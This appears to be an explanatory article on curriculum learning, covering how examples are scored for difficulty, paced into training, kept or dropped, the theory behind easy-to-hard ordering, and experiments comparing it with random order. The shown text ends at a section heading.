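# Curriculum learning from easy to hard examples, and the cost of repeating what a model has already learnt

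## What is curriculum learning, and how is a curriculum built?

Curriculum learning means training a machine-learning model on easy examples first and harder ones later. Ordinary training uses a random order, which a curriculum replaces with an order set by a rule. The idea comes from teaching, where students learn arithmetic before calculus. Researchers have tried it on image classifiers, translation systems, game-playing agents and large language models, hoping to get a better model, or an equally good one with less computation. In *A Survey on Curriculum Learning*, Wang, Chen and Zhu (2020) sum up the experiments on whether it helps with "yes, but not always".

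Most curricula add harder examples as training proceeds but never remove the easy ones, so the model keeps using computation on examples it already predicts almost perfectly.

### Loss, gradient, step

A model here is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training example pairs an input with the output the model should give, such as a photograph with the label "deer", or a stretch of text with the word that follows it. The *loss* on an example is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. For classifiers and language models, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90 per cent, and 2.3 if it was 10 per cent.

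The *gradient* lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. A *training step* computes the gradient and moves every parameter a small distance in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. The *learning rate* scales that distance. In the notation of *Statistical Measures For Defining Curriculum Scoring Function* (2021), a step on example i changes the parameters from w_t to w_t − η∇f_i(w_t), where ∇f_i is the gradient of that example's loss and η is the learning rate.

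In practice, each step averages the gradient over a *batch*, a small group of examples. An *epoch* is one full pass through the training data. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) used 45,000 training images in batches of 128, so one epoch took 352 steps and a standard run of 100 epochs took 35,200. *Held-out data* are examples kept out of training. A low loss on them is evidence that the model has learnt something general, because it cannot have memorised their answers.

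### Starting small

Animal trainers have long taught difficult tricks by starting with easier ones, which psychologists call shaping. Wang and colleagues trace the idea in machine learning to a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. Its designers trained it first on long, light poles and then gradually on shorter, heavier ones.

The experiment later authors cite most is from Elman (1993), *Learning and development in neural networks*. Elman invented a small artificial language in which verbs agree with their subjects and sentences can nest relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". A recurrent network read one word at a time and had to predict the next. This type of network feeds its internal state back in as an extra input, which gives it a kind of memory. When trained on the full language from the start, the network failed even on sentences in its training data.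 It would match a distant subject and verb correctly and then get a neighbouring pair wrong.

Elman then split the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences, with five epochs in each. The first phase had only simple sentences, the next three included 2,500, 5,000 and 7,500 complex ones, and the last had only complex sentences. This time the network learnt the language. Its predictions scored 0.852 on a measure of agreement with the true word probabilities, where 1 is perfect, and it also handled new sentences.

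In a further experiment, Elman left the sentences unchanged and limited the network's memory instead. He wiped its feedback after every third or fourth word at first, then after longer and longer stretches, and finally not at all. The first phase needed 12 epochs instead of five, but the network ended up about as good. Children hear adult language from the start while their own memory grows, so Elman thought this version was more realistic.

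Later researchers challenged this result, reporting that recurrent networks could learn comparable languages without a simplified start. Elman also knew of problems where a network that begins with only part of the data learns the wrong generalisation and never corrects it.

The name "curriculum learning" comes from *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009). One of its experiments trained a network with three hidden layers to tell apart rectangles, ellipses and triangles in small grey images. The easy training set held only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and the target set held shapes of all proportions. The network trained on the easy set until a "switch epoch" and then on the target set, for up to 256 epochs in total. The team tried switch epochs of 0 (no curriculum), 2, 4 and so on up to 128, with 20 random starting points for each, and always measured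 error on the target shapes. Switching at epoch 128, halfway through the maximum training time, gave the lowest error.

To test whether the curriculum network did better only because it had trained on more images, Bengio and colleagues trained another network on both sets mixed together. It did significantly worse than the best curriculum, and about as well as a curriculum that switched sets at epoch 16. They had also tuned the learning rate and network size for training without a curriculum, which put their own method at a disadvantage. The task is still a toy problem with a hand-made notion of "easy".

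Their language experiment was larger but showed a smaller effect. The data were 631 million five-word windows from Wikipedia, and the network had to score the true last word of each window above other words. On its first pass, the curriculum network trained only on the 270 million windows made up entirely of the 5,000 most common words. Each later pass added 5,000 more words, up to 20,000. The comparison network used the full vocabulary throughout. The curriculum network overtook it after about a billion updates, soon after reaching the full vocabulary. Its final average log rank for the correct word was 2.78, against 2.83 for the comparison network, a small but statistically significant difference. If the logarithm is natural, the correct word typically ranked about 16th instead of 17th among 20,000 words.

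Bengio and colleagues also defined a curriculum formally. Let P(z) be the distribution of examples that the model must eventually learn. At each stage λ, which runs from 0 to 1, every example z has a weight W_λ(z) between 0 and 1, and training draws examples from a distribution Q_λ(z) proportional to W_λ(z)P(z). The sequence is a curriculum if the entropy of Q_λ (roughly, its variety) keeps rising, no example's weight ever falls, and every weight equals 1 at the end.

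The condition on the weights excludes any curriculum that drops an example once the model has mastered it. An easy example's share of the training shrinks as others are added, but only until it equals every other example's share. Later authors loosened the definition considerably. Wang and colleagues list versions in which any changing set of weights counts as a curriculum, even one that runs from hard to easy.

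### Score, pace, order

Wu and colleagues describe a curriculum by three ingredients. The *scoring function* gives each example a number for its difficulty. The *pacing function*, g(t), gives the number of examples available at step t. The *order* is easy to hard for a curriculum in the usual sense, hard to easy for an anti-curriculum, or random. With these in hand, the algorithm is short:

1. Score all N training examples, before training starts.
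2. Sort them by score: ascending for a curriculum, descending for an anti-curriculum. For a random curriculum, shuffle them once and keep that order.
3. At step t, take the first g(t) examples on the list.
4. Draw batches from those examples uniformly at random and update the model.
5. Move on to the next step, with a larger g(t), until training ends.

The random curriculum is the most useful control. Like the easy-to-hard curriculum, and unlike ordinary training, it starts with a small pool of examples that grows, but it adds them in random order. If it does as well as the easy-to-hard version, any gain over ordinary training comes from the growing pool and not from the difficulty scores. Wu and colleagues tested this possibility at length.

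The lowest-scoring images may nearly all belong to one or two classes, and a classifier that starts on those learns little about the rest. Wu and colleagues therefore kept the classes balanced in the pool and ordered the images by difficulty within each class, although the algorithm does not include this step.

The algorithm fixes the scores and the schedule before training and does not adjust them to the model's progress. Once an example enters the pool, it stays there regardless of what the model has learnt from it. *Self-paced learning*, a related method, uses the model's current loss to determine which examples are easy.

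### What makes an example difficult?

Sometimes a person chooses how to measure difficulty. Wang and colleagues list sentence length, word rarity, the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree and the number of objects in a picture. One group timed annotators as they answered whether the next image contained, say, an elephant, and treated a slow answer as a sign of a hard image. Such scores are easy to obtain or at least intuitive, but an image that is easy for people may not be easy for a network. Much of the research on image classifiers has therefore turned to scores from a model.

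The simplest of them is the loss of a *reference model*. The experimenter trains a model on the data in the ordinary way, records its loss on every example, and treats a high loss as a sign of difficulty. The loss should be recorded early, because a large network that trains for long enough memorises its training set, and then every example looks easy. Wu and colleagues found this with ResNet-18, a standard image network. After 10 epochs, ranking the images by loss gave a similar order to other difficulty scores, with a correlation of 0.84 against one of them. After 200 epochs, the correlation with every other score was 0.10 or less.

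Another score is the *learned epoch*, the first epoch from which the model classifies the example correctly until training ends. A late learned epoch means the example is hard. For instance, if a model gets an image wrong in epoch 1, right in epoch 2, wrong in epoch 3, and right from epoch 4 onwards, the learned epoch is 4.

The *consistency score*, or c-score, accounts for memorisation by measuring the probability that a model gets an example right when the example was absent from its training data, averaged over many random training sets. Images that resemble many others score near 1, while unusual or wrongly labelled images score near 0, so an easy-to-hard curriculum sorts examples by descending c-score. Wu and colleagues also used a version based on loss, in which easy examples score low. They split the data into four parts, trained a new network on three of them, recorded its loss on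 the fourth, and repeated this until every image had a score.

Each of these scores requires at least one extra training run before the curriculum can begin, and reducing the computation for that run can make the scores less reliable. *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (2026) used a "teacher" model to sort test images into five difficulty levels, then measured an ordinarily trained network's accuracy on each level. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest when the teacher was trained on all the data, but hardly differed between levels when the teacher was trained on a tenth of it. Another way to reduce the computation is to use a network already trained on a different dataset, as Hacohen and Weinshall (2019) did in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*. They suspected that scores from such a network are more reliable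 for easy examples than for hard ones.

The training sets of large language models are so big that even one extra pass with a model is a burden. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, wanted measures that a computer can take from the text itself at little cost. Five of the six they settled on are of that kind:

- the compression ratio, which reflects how far a compression program can shrink the text (repetitive, regular text shrinks a lot);
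- lexical diversity, measured by a statistic called MTLD, which is roughly how long a stretch of text runs before repeated words pull its share of distinct words below a set level;
- Flesch Reading Ease, a readability formula;
- the length in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes;
- fertility, the average number of tokens per word, which is high for unusual words.

The sixth, perplexity, is a language model's loss on the text in another form, and it does need a trained model.

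For images, these scores measure more or less the same thing. Six scores that Wu and colleagues computed from two networks ranked the pictures in broadly the same order. Zhang and colleagues chose their six text scores from fifteen candidates because they overlapped little, so a document can be easy by its compression ratio and hard by its vocabulary. Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP*, reviewed 107 curricula from 90 papers on language processing and concluded that researchers had used "difficulty" for several different properties. Some scores put wrong or ambiguous examples at the hard end, so a curriculum built on them partly works as a filter against bad data. Easy-to-hard training can therefore help for different reasons in different papers.

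### A curriculum of ten examples

The simplest pacing function grows the pool in a straight line. It has two parameters: b is the share of the data available at the start, and a is the share of training that passes before all the data is in use. With N examples and T steps in total,

g(t) = N · min(1, b + (1 − b) · t / (aT)).

The pool holds bN examples at t = 0 and all N by t = aT, after which the "min" keeps it at N. If b = 1 or a = 0, all the data is available from the beginning, and training proceeds as it would without a curriculum.

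For example, a reference model might have these losses on ten images: A 0.9, B 0.1, C 2.3, D 0.4, E 0.05, F 1.2, G 0.6, H 0.2, I 3.1 and J 0.7. Image I has the wrong label, which is why its loss is so high. Sorted from easy to hard, the images are E, B, H, D, G, J, A, F, C, I.

Suppose training lasts ten rounds, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, and t is the number of rounds already finished. Then aT = 8, and the formula reduces to g(t) = 2 + t until the pool is full. In round 4, t = 3 and the pool holds 10 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 3/8) = 5 images.

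| Round | Images in the pool | New in this round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | E, B |
| 2 | 3 | H |
| 3 | 4 | D |
| 4 | 5 | G |
| 5 | 6 | J |
| 6 | 7 | A |
| 7 | 8 | F |
| 8 | 9 | C |
| 9 | 10 | I |
| 10 | 10 | none |

An anti-curriculum with the same pacing would begin with I and C, so the mislabelled image would be half of what the model first trains on. A random curriculum could begin with any pair, such as G and C.

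If the model goes through the whole pool once in each round, it trains on E and B ten times each, on F four times and on I twice. That makes 64 presentations in all, 44 of them of the five easiest images. Ordinary training for ten rounds would take 100 presentations, so this curriculum uses less computation. The two methods use the same computation if each round of the curriculum instead draws ten images at random from the pool, with repeats. Image I still comes up about twice, but image E, which needs the training least, comes up about 20 times on average (the sum of ten draws per round divided by pool sizes of 2, 3, 4 and so on), compared with ten times in ordinary training.

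Other pacing functions are nonlinear. Wang and colleagues describe a root function, which adds examples quickly at first and slowly later. Its inventors slowed the later additions because new examples are sampled less often from a large pool, and they wanted to give the model time to learn each new group. A geometric function adds examples slowly at first and quickly later, so the model trains on the easy data for longer. With b = 0.2, the linear pool holds 60 per cent of the data halfway to the point where all data is in use, compared with 72 per cent for the root pool and 45 per cent for the geometric pool.

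A step function is even cruder. It keeps the small starting pool for a while, then adds all the remaining examples at once. Hacohen and Weinshall found that a single step improved accuracy about as much as a gradual exponential schedule. Because a single step uses the scores only to choose a small group of the easiest examples, most of the benefit in their experiments seems to have come at the very beginning of training.

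Zhang and colleagues use "linear" in a different sense from the formula above. They divide their texts into ten groups by difficulty and call the pacing linear when each group supplies the same number of tokens. Their scheme has no a or b and does not keep a growing pool.

### Keeping the easy data or leaving it behind

The ten-image example used a *cumulative* curriculum, in which the training pool only grows. A *staged* curriculum trains on one group at a time, from easiest to hardest, and never returns to an earlier group. The literature often calls the cumulative version Baby Steps and the staged version One-Pass.

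The founding experiments include both cumulative and staged curricula. Bengio and colleagues' vocabulary experiment was cumulative, because a window of common words still qualified when the vocabulary grew. Their shapes experiment was staged, because training on the easy set ended when the network switched to the harder set, although that set, with shapes of all proportions, can still include an occasional square or circle. Elman reduced the share of simple sentences in each phase until none remained.

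The choice between a staged and a cumulative curriculum changes what a model trains on even when the scores and pacing are identical. Toborek and colleagues illustrate this with 67,349 sentences from a standard sentiment dataset, sorted by length and added in five equal stages. In the third stage, a staged curriculum uses only the 13,470 sentences just added, while a cumulative one uses all 40,410 added so far. Each new sentence therefore comes up a third as often in the cumulative curriculum, and two thirds of the training in that stage goes to sentences from earlier stages.

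The argument for keeping easy data is that it helps prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples can undo what a network learnt from old ones. Wang and colleagues suggest this is one reason staged curricula often do worse.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Curriculum Learning for Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, Cirik, Hovy and Morency (2016) compared a cumulative curriculum with a staged one. In both, the model trained on the current data until its results on held-out examples had stopped improving for a set number of epochs. The cumulative version then added the next group of examples to that data, while the staged version replaced the data with the next group. On a sentiment task, the cumulative curriculum reached 47.4 per cent accuracy and the staged one 45.7. Random order reached 46.8, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, so the cumulative curriculum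 was not clearly better than random order.

Their other task was to add up twenty digits, and they read off each network's prediction after every digit. The cumulative network kept close to a running total, predicting 26.8 after seven digits that summed to 26. The staged network predicted 4.3 at that point and later 87 when the true total was 65, but its final prediction was 82.5, close to the correct answer of 82. It had apparently learnt some other method that worked for full-length sequences. The networks trained in random order also kept a running total, so a cumulative curriculum is not necessary for that.

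Keeping the easy data in later stages adds training steps. According to *Dual-Criterion Curriculum Learning* (2026), a cumulative schedule with K equal groups takes (K + 1)/2 times as many steps as a staged one. With the ten images in five pairs and one pass per stage, the staged curriculum needs 10 presentations and the cumulative one needs 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 = 30, which matches the formula. The easiest pair accounts for ten of those 30 and the hardest pair for two. Whether the repetition prevents forgetting or only covers what the model already knows depends on the example, and neither kind of curriculum includes a check for this.

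Toborek and colleagues found in their survey that most researchers use the cumulative design, which keeps repeating easy examples as harder ones are added. They also describe an intermediate design, in which an example may stay for several stages before being removed for good. This is the closest of their categories to dropping what the model has mastered, and they found it rare and little explored. Few experiments compare these designs while holding the difficulty score fixed.

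In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training on general text, a language model often sees each document only once, which produces the staged design by default. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) models such a curriculum as a stream of documents sorted by difficulty, where q(t) is the difficulty rank reached after a fraction t of the training steps. With q(t) = t, the model moves through the ranking at an even pace. With q(t) = √t, it reaches hard text sooner, and with q(t) = t², it stays longer on easy text. Because no document is repeated, any waste must come from easy documents that resemble one another.

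### Easy, high-loss or high-impact?

Behind a curriculum stands a preference about which examples deserve the next training step, and it has two rivals.

A curriculum gives priority to easy examples, at least early on. Bengio and colleagues argued that a learner "wastes less time" this way on noisy examples and on examples it is not yet ready for. In the same paper, they observed that some examples are "too easy" to improve the current model much, and they would have liked a learner to concentrate on examples at the limit of what it can do.

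*Loss-based selection* does the opposite and selects the examples on which the current model does worst. The model seems to have the most left to learn from these, and mastered examples drop out automatically because their loss is low. An anti-curriculum also prioritises hard examples, but it ranks them once, before training, whereas loss-based selection ranks them again as the model changes.

The two preferences conflict less than they appear to, because they can refer to loss under different models. *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions* (2018) analysed linear regression and a basic form of classification, two simple problems in which training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Training went faster with an early bias towards examples that have a low loss under the *best possible* model. Among examples equal on that measure, it went faster with a preference for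 those that have a high loss under the *current* model. The ideal example was one that a good model would get right and the current model still gets wrong. With noisy data, the two losses tend to rise and fall together, and a rule based only on current loss cannot separate them. Experiments are needed to establish how far the result applies to deep networks, whose loss surfaces are much less orderly.

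*Impact-based selection* prefers the examples that are expected to lower held-out loss most if the model trains on them now. For example, midway through training on the ten images, the model might have a loss of 0.02 on E, 1.5 on F and 4.0 on the mislabelled I. Choosing easy examples would favour E, which has almost nothing left to teach the model. Choosing examples with high loss would favour I, and the model would take a large step towards a wrong answer. Impact-based selection would favour F, provided that what the model learns from it also helps with images outside the training set. Measuring each candidate's effect exactly would require a trial training step on that candidate and a new measurement of held-out loss. Doing this for every candidate would take far more computation than training on them all, so practical methods have to estimate the effect.

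## Why would training on easy examples first help?

Bengio and colleagues thought that a curriculum could save time otherwise spent on examples that are noisy or that the model isn't ready for, and could also lead the model to better final parameters. A deep network's loss has many local minima, which are parameter settings that no small change improves, and a network that starts on easy examples may settle in a better one. Theorists have since proved versions of both ideas in simplified models, under assumptions that mostly don't hold for deep networks.

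### Solving a smoother problem first

The idea about better minima comes from continuation methods, which chemists have used to find good configurations of molecules. The loss can be pictured as a landscape, where each position is a setting of the parameters and the height is the loss at that setting. If the landscape is full of small hollows, training from a random position can get stuck in a shallow one. A continuation method first blurs the landscape until only the broad valleys are left and finds the bottom of one. It then sharpens the landscape in small stages, moving the parameters to the nearby minimum each time. Formally, the method defines a family of losses C_λ(θ) over the parameters θ, where C_0 is easy to minimise and C_1 is the real objective. It follows a minimum as λ rises from 0 to 1.

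A curriculum also changes the loss from stage to stage, because each stage averages over different examples. In their shapes experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained networks with and without a curriculum on the target shapes until they stopped improving. The two groups ended with different error rates, which the team took as a sign that the networks had reached different minima. Training on the easy shapes alone gave poor results, so the second stage, on the target shapes, was necessary.

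Leaving out hard examples does not necessarily smooth the loss the way a continuation method does. A deep network's loss on the easy images alone still has many minima. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that even a true continuation method does not guarantee the best minimum. *Principled Curriculum Learning using Parameter Continuation Methods* (2025), which tries to bring curriculum learning and continuation methods closer together, concludes that no single λ smoothly covers all the families of minima of a neural network.

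A theorem in *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives conditions for an easy first stage to reduce the total number of steps. Let θ_0 be the starting parameters, θ* the optimum of the real problem, θ_e* the optimum of the easy problem, and ε_e the distance from θ_e* at which the first stage stops. The theorem requires

‖θ_e* − θ*‖ ≤ ‖θ_0 − θ*‖ − ε_e and κ_e < κ.

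The condition number κ measures how unevenly the loss curves in different directions, and gradient descent is slow when κ is high. Training on easy examples first helps only if the easy problem is better conditioned than the real one and its optimum is closer to the real optimum than the starting point is. If training starts 10 units from the real optimum and the first stage stops 1 unit from the easy one, the two optima must be at most 9 units apart to guarantee that the first stage ends no farther from the real optimum than it began. The easy stage must also save more steps later than it takes. A deep network has no single optimum from which to measure these distances, and nobody knows them before training.

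### Less noisy gradients

The gradient of a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the data. In *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018) tested whether easy images give a better estimate than hard ones. They took batches of 100 images from each end of the difficulty ranking and computed the angle between the batch gradient and the full gradient. At the start of training, the gradients of the easy batches were much closer in direction to the full gradient. The gap had shrunk considerably after 10 epochs and was insignificant after 20.

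Less noise can therefore explain a faster start, and Weinshall and colleagues saw faster early learning in all their experiments. It explains less about the final result. On a task with five kinds of small mammal, the curriculum made no difference to the final accuracy of a network with 1.2 million parameters, but it raised the final accuracy of one with only 4,557. The team suggested that consistent early steps may help a network escape a poor minimum, which would connect this argument to the previous one, but they did not test that directly.

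Easy examples can also be less noisy. Bengio and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 50 points from two overlapping clouds. When they used only the points on the correct side of the best possible boundary, the error on new points fell from 17.1 to 16.3 per cent. This result supports removing noisy points permanently, whereas a curriculum adds them later. Choosing which points to keep also required knowing the best boundary in advance.

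### Easy for the best model, hard for the current one

*Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions*, by Weinshall and Amir, states the noise argument mathematically. It studies convex problems, which have no poor local minima, so the order of the examples can affect only the speed of training. In linear regression, the model predicts x·w from the inputs x and the weights w, and the loss is the squared error. The best possible weights are w̄, and the current ones are w_t. An example's difficulty can be measured by Ψ, the size of its error under w̄, or by Υ, the size of its error under w_t. The progress Δ is how much one training step reduces the squared distance between the current weights and w̄.

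Averaged over examples with the same Ψ, the progress is

Δ(Ψ) = 4η E[r²λ²cos²ϑ] − 4η² E[r⁴λ²cos²ϑ] − 4η²Ψ² E[r²].

Here η is the learning rate, r the length of x, λ the distance from w_t to w̄, and ϑ the angle between x and the direction of w̄. The first term is the movement towards w̄, and the second corrects for overshooting. The third is the progress lost by fitting errors that even the best model would make. Only this term contains Ψ, and it is negative, so progress falls as Ψ rises. The derivation assumes that the best model's errors are equally likely to be positive or negative.

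Weinshall and Amir's other result compares examples on which the best model has the same error, Ψ. Among these, progress *rises* with the current error, Υ, if the learning rate is small and the data meet a condition on their distribution. Because Ψ is the same for all of them, a larger current error tends to reflect something the model can still learn.

Fitting a line y = wx to four points is enough to show that the results are compatible. The best slope for these points is 2. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, a gradient step on one point changes w by 0.2(y − wx)x.

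| Point | x | y | Loss at the best slope | Loss at w = 0 | Progress from w = 0 | Loss at w = 1.8 | Progress from w = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.44 | 0.04 | 0.014 |
| Q | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| R | 1 | 5 | 9 | 25 | 3.00 | 10.24 | −0.154 |
| S | 1 | −1 | 9 | 1 | −0.84 | 7.84 | −0.538 |

P and Q both lie on the best line, and a step on P, which has the higher current loss, makes more progress. R and S both have a loss of 9 at the best slope, and again the one with the higher current loss makes more progress. P, R and S have the same x, so comparing P with the other two shows the effect of Ψ. From w = 0, R and S make an average progress of 1.08, less than P's 1.44. The difference of 0.36 is the third term of the formula, 4 × 0.1² × 9.

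Selecting examples only by current loss would pick R both times. This works from w = 0, because R's error happens to push the slope in the right direction. From w = 1.8, the step on R overshoots to 2.44, which is farther from 2 than before, while P still helps despite its tiny loss. Weinshall and Amir prove more generally that, if Ψ is free to vary, there are always weights near the best ones from which progress falls as current loss rises. This is why curricula and loss-based selection conflict. A curriculum with ideal scores would use only Ψ and keep selecting Q after the model had learnt it, while loss-based selection uses only Υ and keeps selecting R and S.

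The case for easy examples depends heavily on the learning rate η, because Ψ is multiplied by η² in the formula. At η = 0.1, the errors in R and S reduce the progress that P makes from w = 0 by 25 per cent. At η = 0.01, they reduce it by about 2 per cent. Averaging over a larger batch also makes this reduction smaller.

The formula also supports avoiding examples with a high Ψ more strongly than it supports postponing them. These examples reduce progress by the same amount at every distance from the optimum, while the useful movement shrinks as the model gets closer. They therefore do the most relative harm late in training, which is when a curriculum introduces them. Including them requires a separate reason, such as that the easy examples do not cover the whole task.

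For a linear classifier, Weinshall and Amir used the hinge loss, which is zero once an example is on the correct side of the boundary by a set margin. Such an example produces no update, so computing its loss is wasted work. With this loss, easier examples (those with a lower Ψ) help more only under further conditions. When the current weights point roughly the right way, this holds only among examples above a threshold of difficulty. Below that threshold, Weinshall and Amir constructed data on which harder examples help more.

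Nobody knows the best model in advance, so Weinshall and Amir suggest estimating Ψ with a stronger network or an earlier version of the same model. In deep learning, many networks can fit the data about equally well, and Ψ may depend on which one is used as the reference.

### Does the early advantage last?

Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, asked whether an early advantage from a curriculum lasts through the rest of training. In their model, a single-layer "teacher" network labels the examples and a single-layer "student" network learns from them. The labels depend on only half of the inputs, so the student has to learn which inputs matter and how to weight them. The irrelevant inputs are zero in easy examples and vary as much as the relevant ones in hard examples. Bengio and colleagues had earlier run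 a small experiment of this kind, in which the curriculum reduced the error after 200 examples. Saglietti and colleagues derived the average learning curves mathematically in the limit of very many inputs.

They first let the student see each example only once. When they tuned the settings separately for each order, easy-to-hard was generally best, random order second and hard-to-easy last. The curriculum mainly sped up learning and changed the final accuracy little. It gave no benefit when every input was relevant. Similarly, when people learnt to classify cartoon demons in an experiment, an easy start helped if 75 per cent of the features were irrelevant, but not if all were relevant.

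The ranking also depended on the settings, and training from hard to easy worked best when the initial weights were large. Saglietti and colleagues think such effects may explain why published experiments disagree about which order is better.

The advantage disappeared when the student could go over its data repeatedly. With a convex loss and training to convergence, the final weights depend only on the data in the last stage. To keep some of what was learnt in the easy stage, Saglietti and colleagues added a penalty to the loss, (γ/2)‖W_2 − W_1‖², which pulls the second-stage weights W_2 towards the first-stage weights W_1. With the penalty, the curriculum noticeably improved the final accuracy when few of the inputs were relevant.

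They also tested the method on pairs of photographs placed side by side. The network had to name the object in the left photograph and ignore the right one, which was fainter in the easy examples. The curriculum with the penalty helped, especially when much of the data was easy. This network also had only one layer. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so an early stage of training could in principle have a lasting effect even without a penalty, but Saglietti and colleagues saw no clear sign of this in published experiments.

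The best order also depends on the learning rate. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) calculated the best order of difficulty in a model where the experimenter controls difficulty throughout training. With a fixed learning rate, the best order could be easy, then hard, then easy again. When the learning rate could also vary during training, easy-to-hard was best in every setting considered. An experiment that adds a curriculum to a learning-rate schedule tuned for random order may therefore give a misleading estimate of the curriculum's effect.

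### Parity functions

A curriculum can let a network learn a parity function in a reasonable time when it would otherwise not learn it at all. The input is a string of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k bits matter. If the inputs are uniformly random, the label has no correlation with any function of fewer than k bits. A guess that includes all but one of the right bits therefore does no better than a random guess, so the gradient gives almost no information about which bits to use.

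Sparse inputs, in which nearly all bits are +1, make it easier to identify the k bits that determine the label. If exactly one bit is −1, the label is −1 only if that bit is one of the k relevant bits. More generally, if μ is the average value of a bit, each relevant bit has a covariance of μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1) with the label, while each irrelevant bit has zero covariance. In the uniform case, where μ = 0, the covariance is also zero for relevant bits if k is at least 2.

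In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) proved that a two-layer network can learn a parity of k out of d bits with computation polynomial in d if it trains first on sparse inputs and then on uniform ones. Without a curriculum, gradient methods of limited precision need d^Ω(k) steps, where the exponent grows with k. In an experiment with k = 20 and d = 100, which allows about 5 × 10^20 possible sets of bits, the curriculum network learnt the parity in 16,000 epochs, while the ordinary one was still no better than chance after 25,000. The curriculum network's error on uniform inputs also stayed at 50 per cent during the sparse stage and dropped quickly only after the switch, so held-out error would not have shown that the easy stage was helping.

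The two networks in this comparison differed in their data as well as its order, because the ordinary network never saw any sparse inputs. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, removed that difference by drawing both methods' examples from the same mixture of sparse and uniform inputs. If the share of sparse inputs is below d^(−4), a curriculum that starts with them needs about d steps, and ordinary training needs at least about d². The few sparse inputs have almost no influence on the gradient from a random batch, but they determine the gradient when the network trains on them alone.

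The proof covers an extreme case in which, for d = 100 and ignoring constant factors, fewer than one input in 100 million would be sparse. The proof also assumes that the network trains one layer at a time, with a loss function chosen to simplify the mathematics. The lower limit for ordinary training applies only to gradient descent with added noise.

Abbe and colleagues then dropped most of these assumptions and trained all layers of a deeper network together to compute the parity of 5 bits out of 100. Training with the curriculum took the same number of steps regardless of the share of sparse inputs, while ordinary training took more steps as sparse inputs became rarer. When half the inputs were sparse, the curriculum was worse than ordinary training. The curriculum helps by concentrating examples that are both rare and informative, and the easy examples in an ordinary dataset are often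 neither.

A curriculum also fails if the easy examples follow a different rule from the hard ones. Cornacchia and Mossel defined a function that is the parity of one set of bits when few bits are +1, and the parity of an unrelated set otherwise. A training stage that covers only one case doesn't help the network learn the other. They proved that every curriculum with a fixed number of stages fails on some function of this type. Abbe and colleagues found a milder problem with the sum of two parities, where starting on sparse inputs mostly helped the network learn the shorter parity.

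### Reasoning in language models

Multi-step reasoning problems seem to suit this theory because hard ones combine easier ones. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) argues that the parity results need tailored data, special architectures or unusual training methods. It gives structural conditions under which a step-by-step curriculum exponentially reduces the number of examples needed. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) studies models that improve by training on their own output, and gives a condition under which an easy-to-hard order has a higher lower bound on final performance than the baseline. A higher lower bound does not ensure a better result, though the paper's simulations and experiments on mathematical problems were consistent with the theory.

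*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) tested the idea on artificial deduction problems that combine simpler steps, using several families of language models. With a fixed training budget, easy-to-hard order had no consistent advantage over random order, either in supervised training or in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for correct answers. The paper suggests that the models may pick up surface patterns instead of the logical rules. If so, solving the easy problems would not teach them what they need for the hard ones.

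## Does easy-to-hard order beat random order on a fixed dataset?

Easy-to-hard order does not beat random order on clean images when there is enough training time. Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 image classifiers in the largest controlled test so far, and no order gave a significant gain over ordinary training. Easy-to-hard order did help when they cut training very short or gave many images the wrong label. With wrong labels, at least part of the gain came from never showing the network the mislabelled images.

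### Networks already learn easy images first

Networks that receive images in random order still learn them in a fairly consistent order. Wu and colleagues showed this with CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. For 142 combinations of network design and training method, they recorded when the network learnt each image for good (its learned epoch). The order was similar across convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, but noticeably different for fully connected networks, which have a simpler design.

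Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, also found that weak and strong networks learned the same examples first, and that the strong ones then went on to learn more. This pattern held on many image datasets and one text dataset but disappeared on some artificial datasets, so it depends on the data. It also seems to extend to language models. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between the learning orders of two models trained on different mixtures of text.

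The order is less consistent for individual images. Rampp, Milling and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Definition of Difficulty Matter?*, changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the batches. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between rankings from different seeds was 0.59 when images were ranked by the epoch in which the model learned them, and 0.51 when they were ranked by final loss, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated. An image's place in a curriculum therefore depends partly on chance, unless the experimenter averages the scores over several runs.

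Wu and colleagues also tested whether a curriculum changes the order of learning. They trained networks on a fifth of the images for most of the run and then on all of them. Starting with the hardest fifth made the networks learn hard images sooner, while starting with the easiest kept the learning order close to that of ordinary training. An easy-to-hard curriculum mostly imposes an order the network would follow anyway, which may be one reason it adds so little.

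### 180 schedules in three orders

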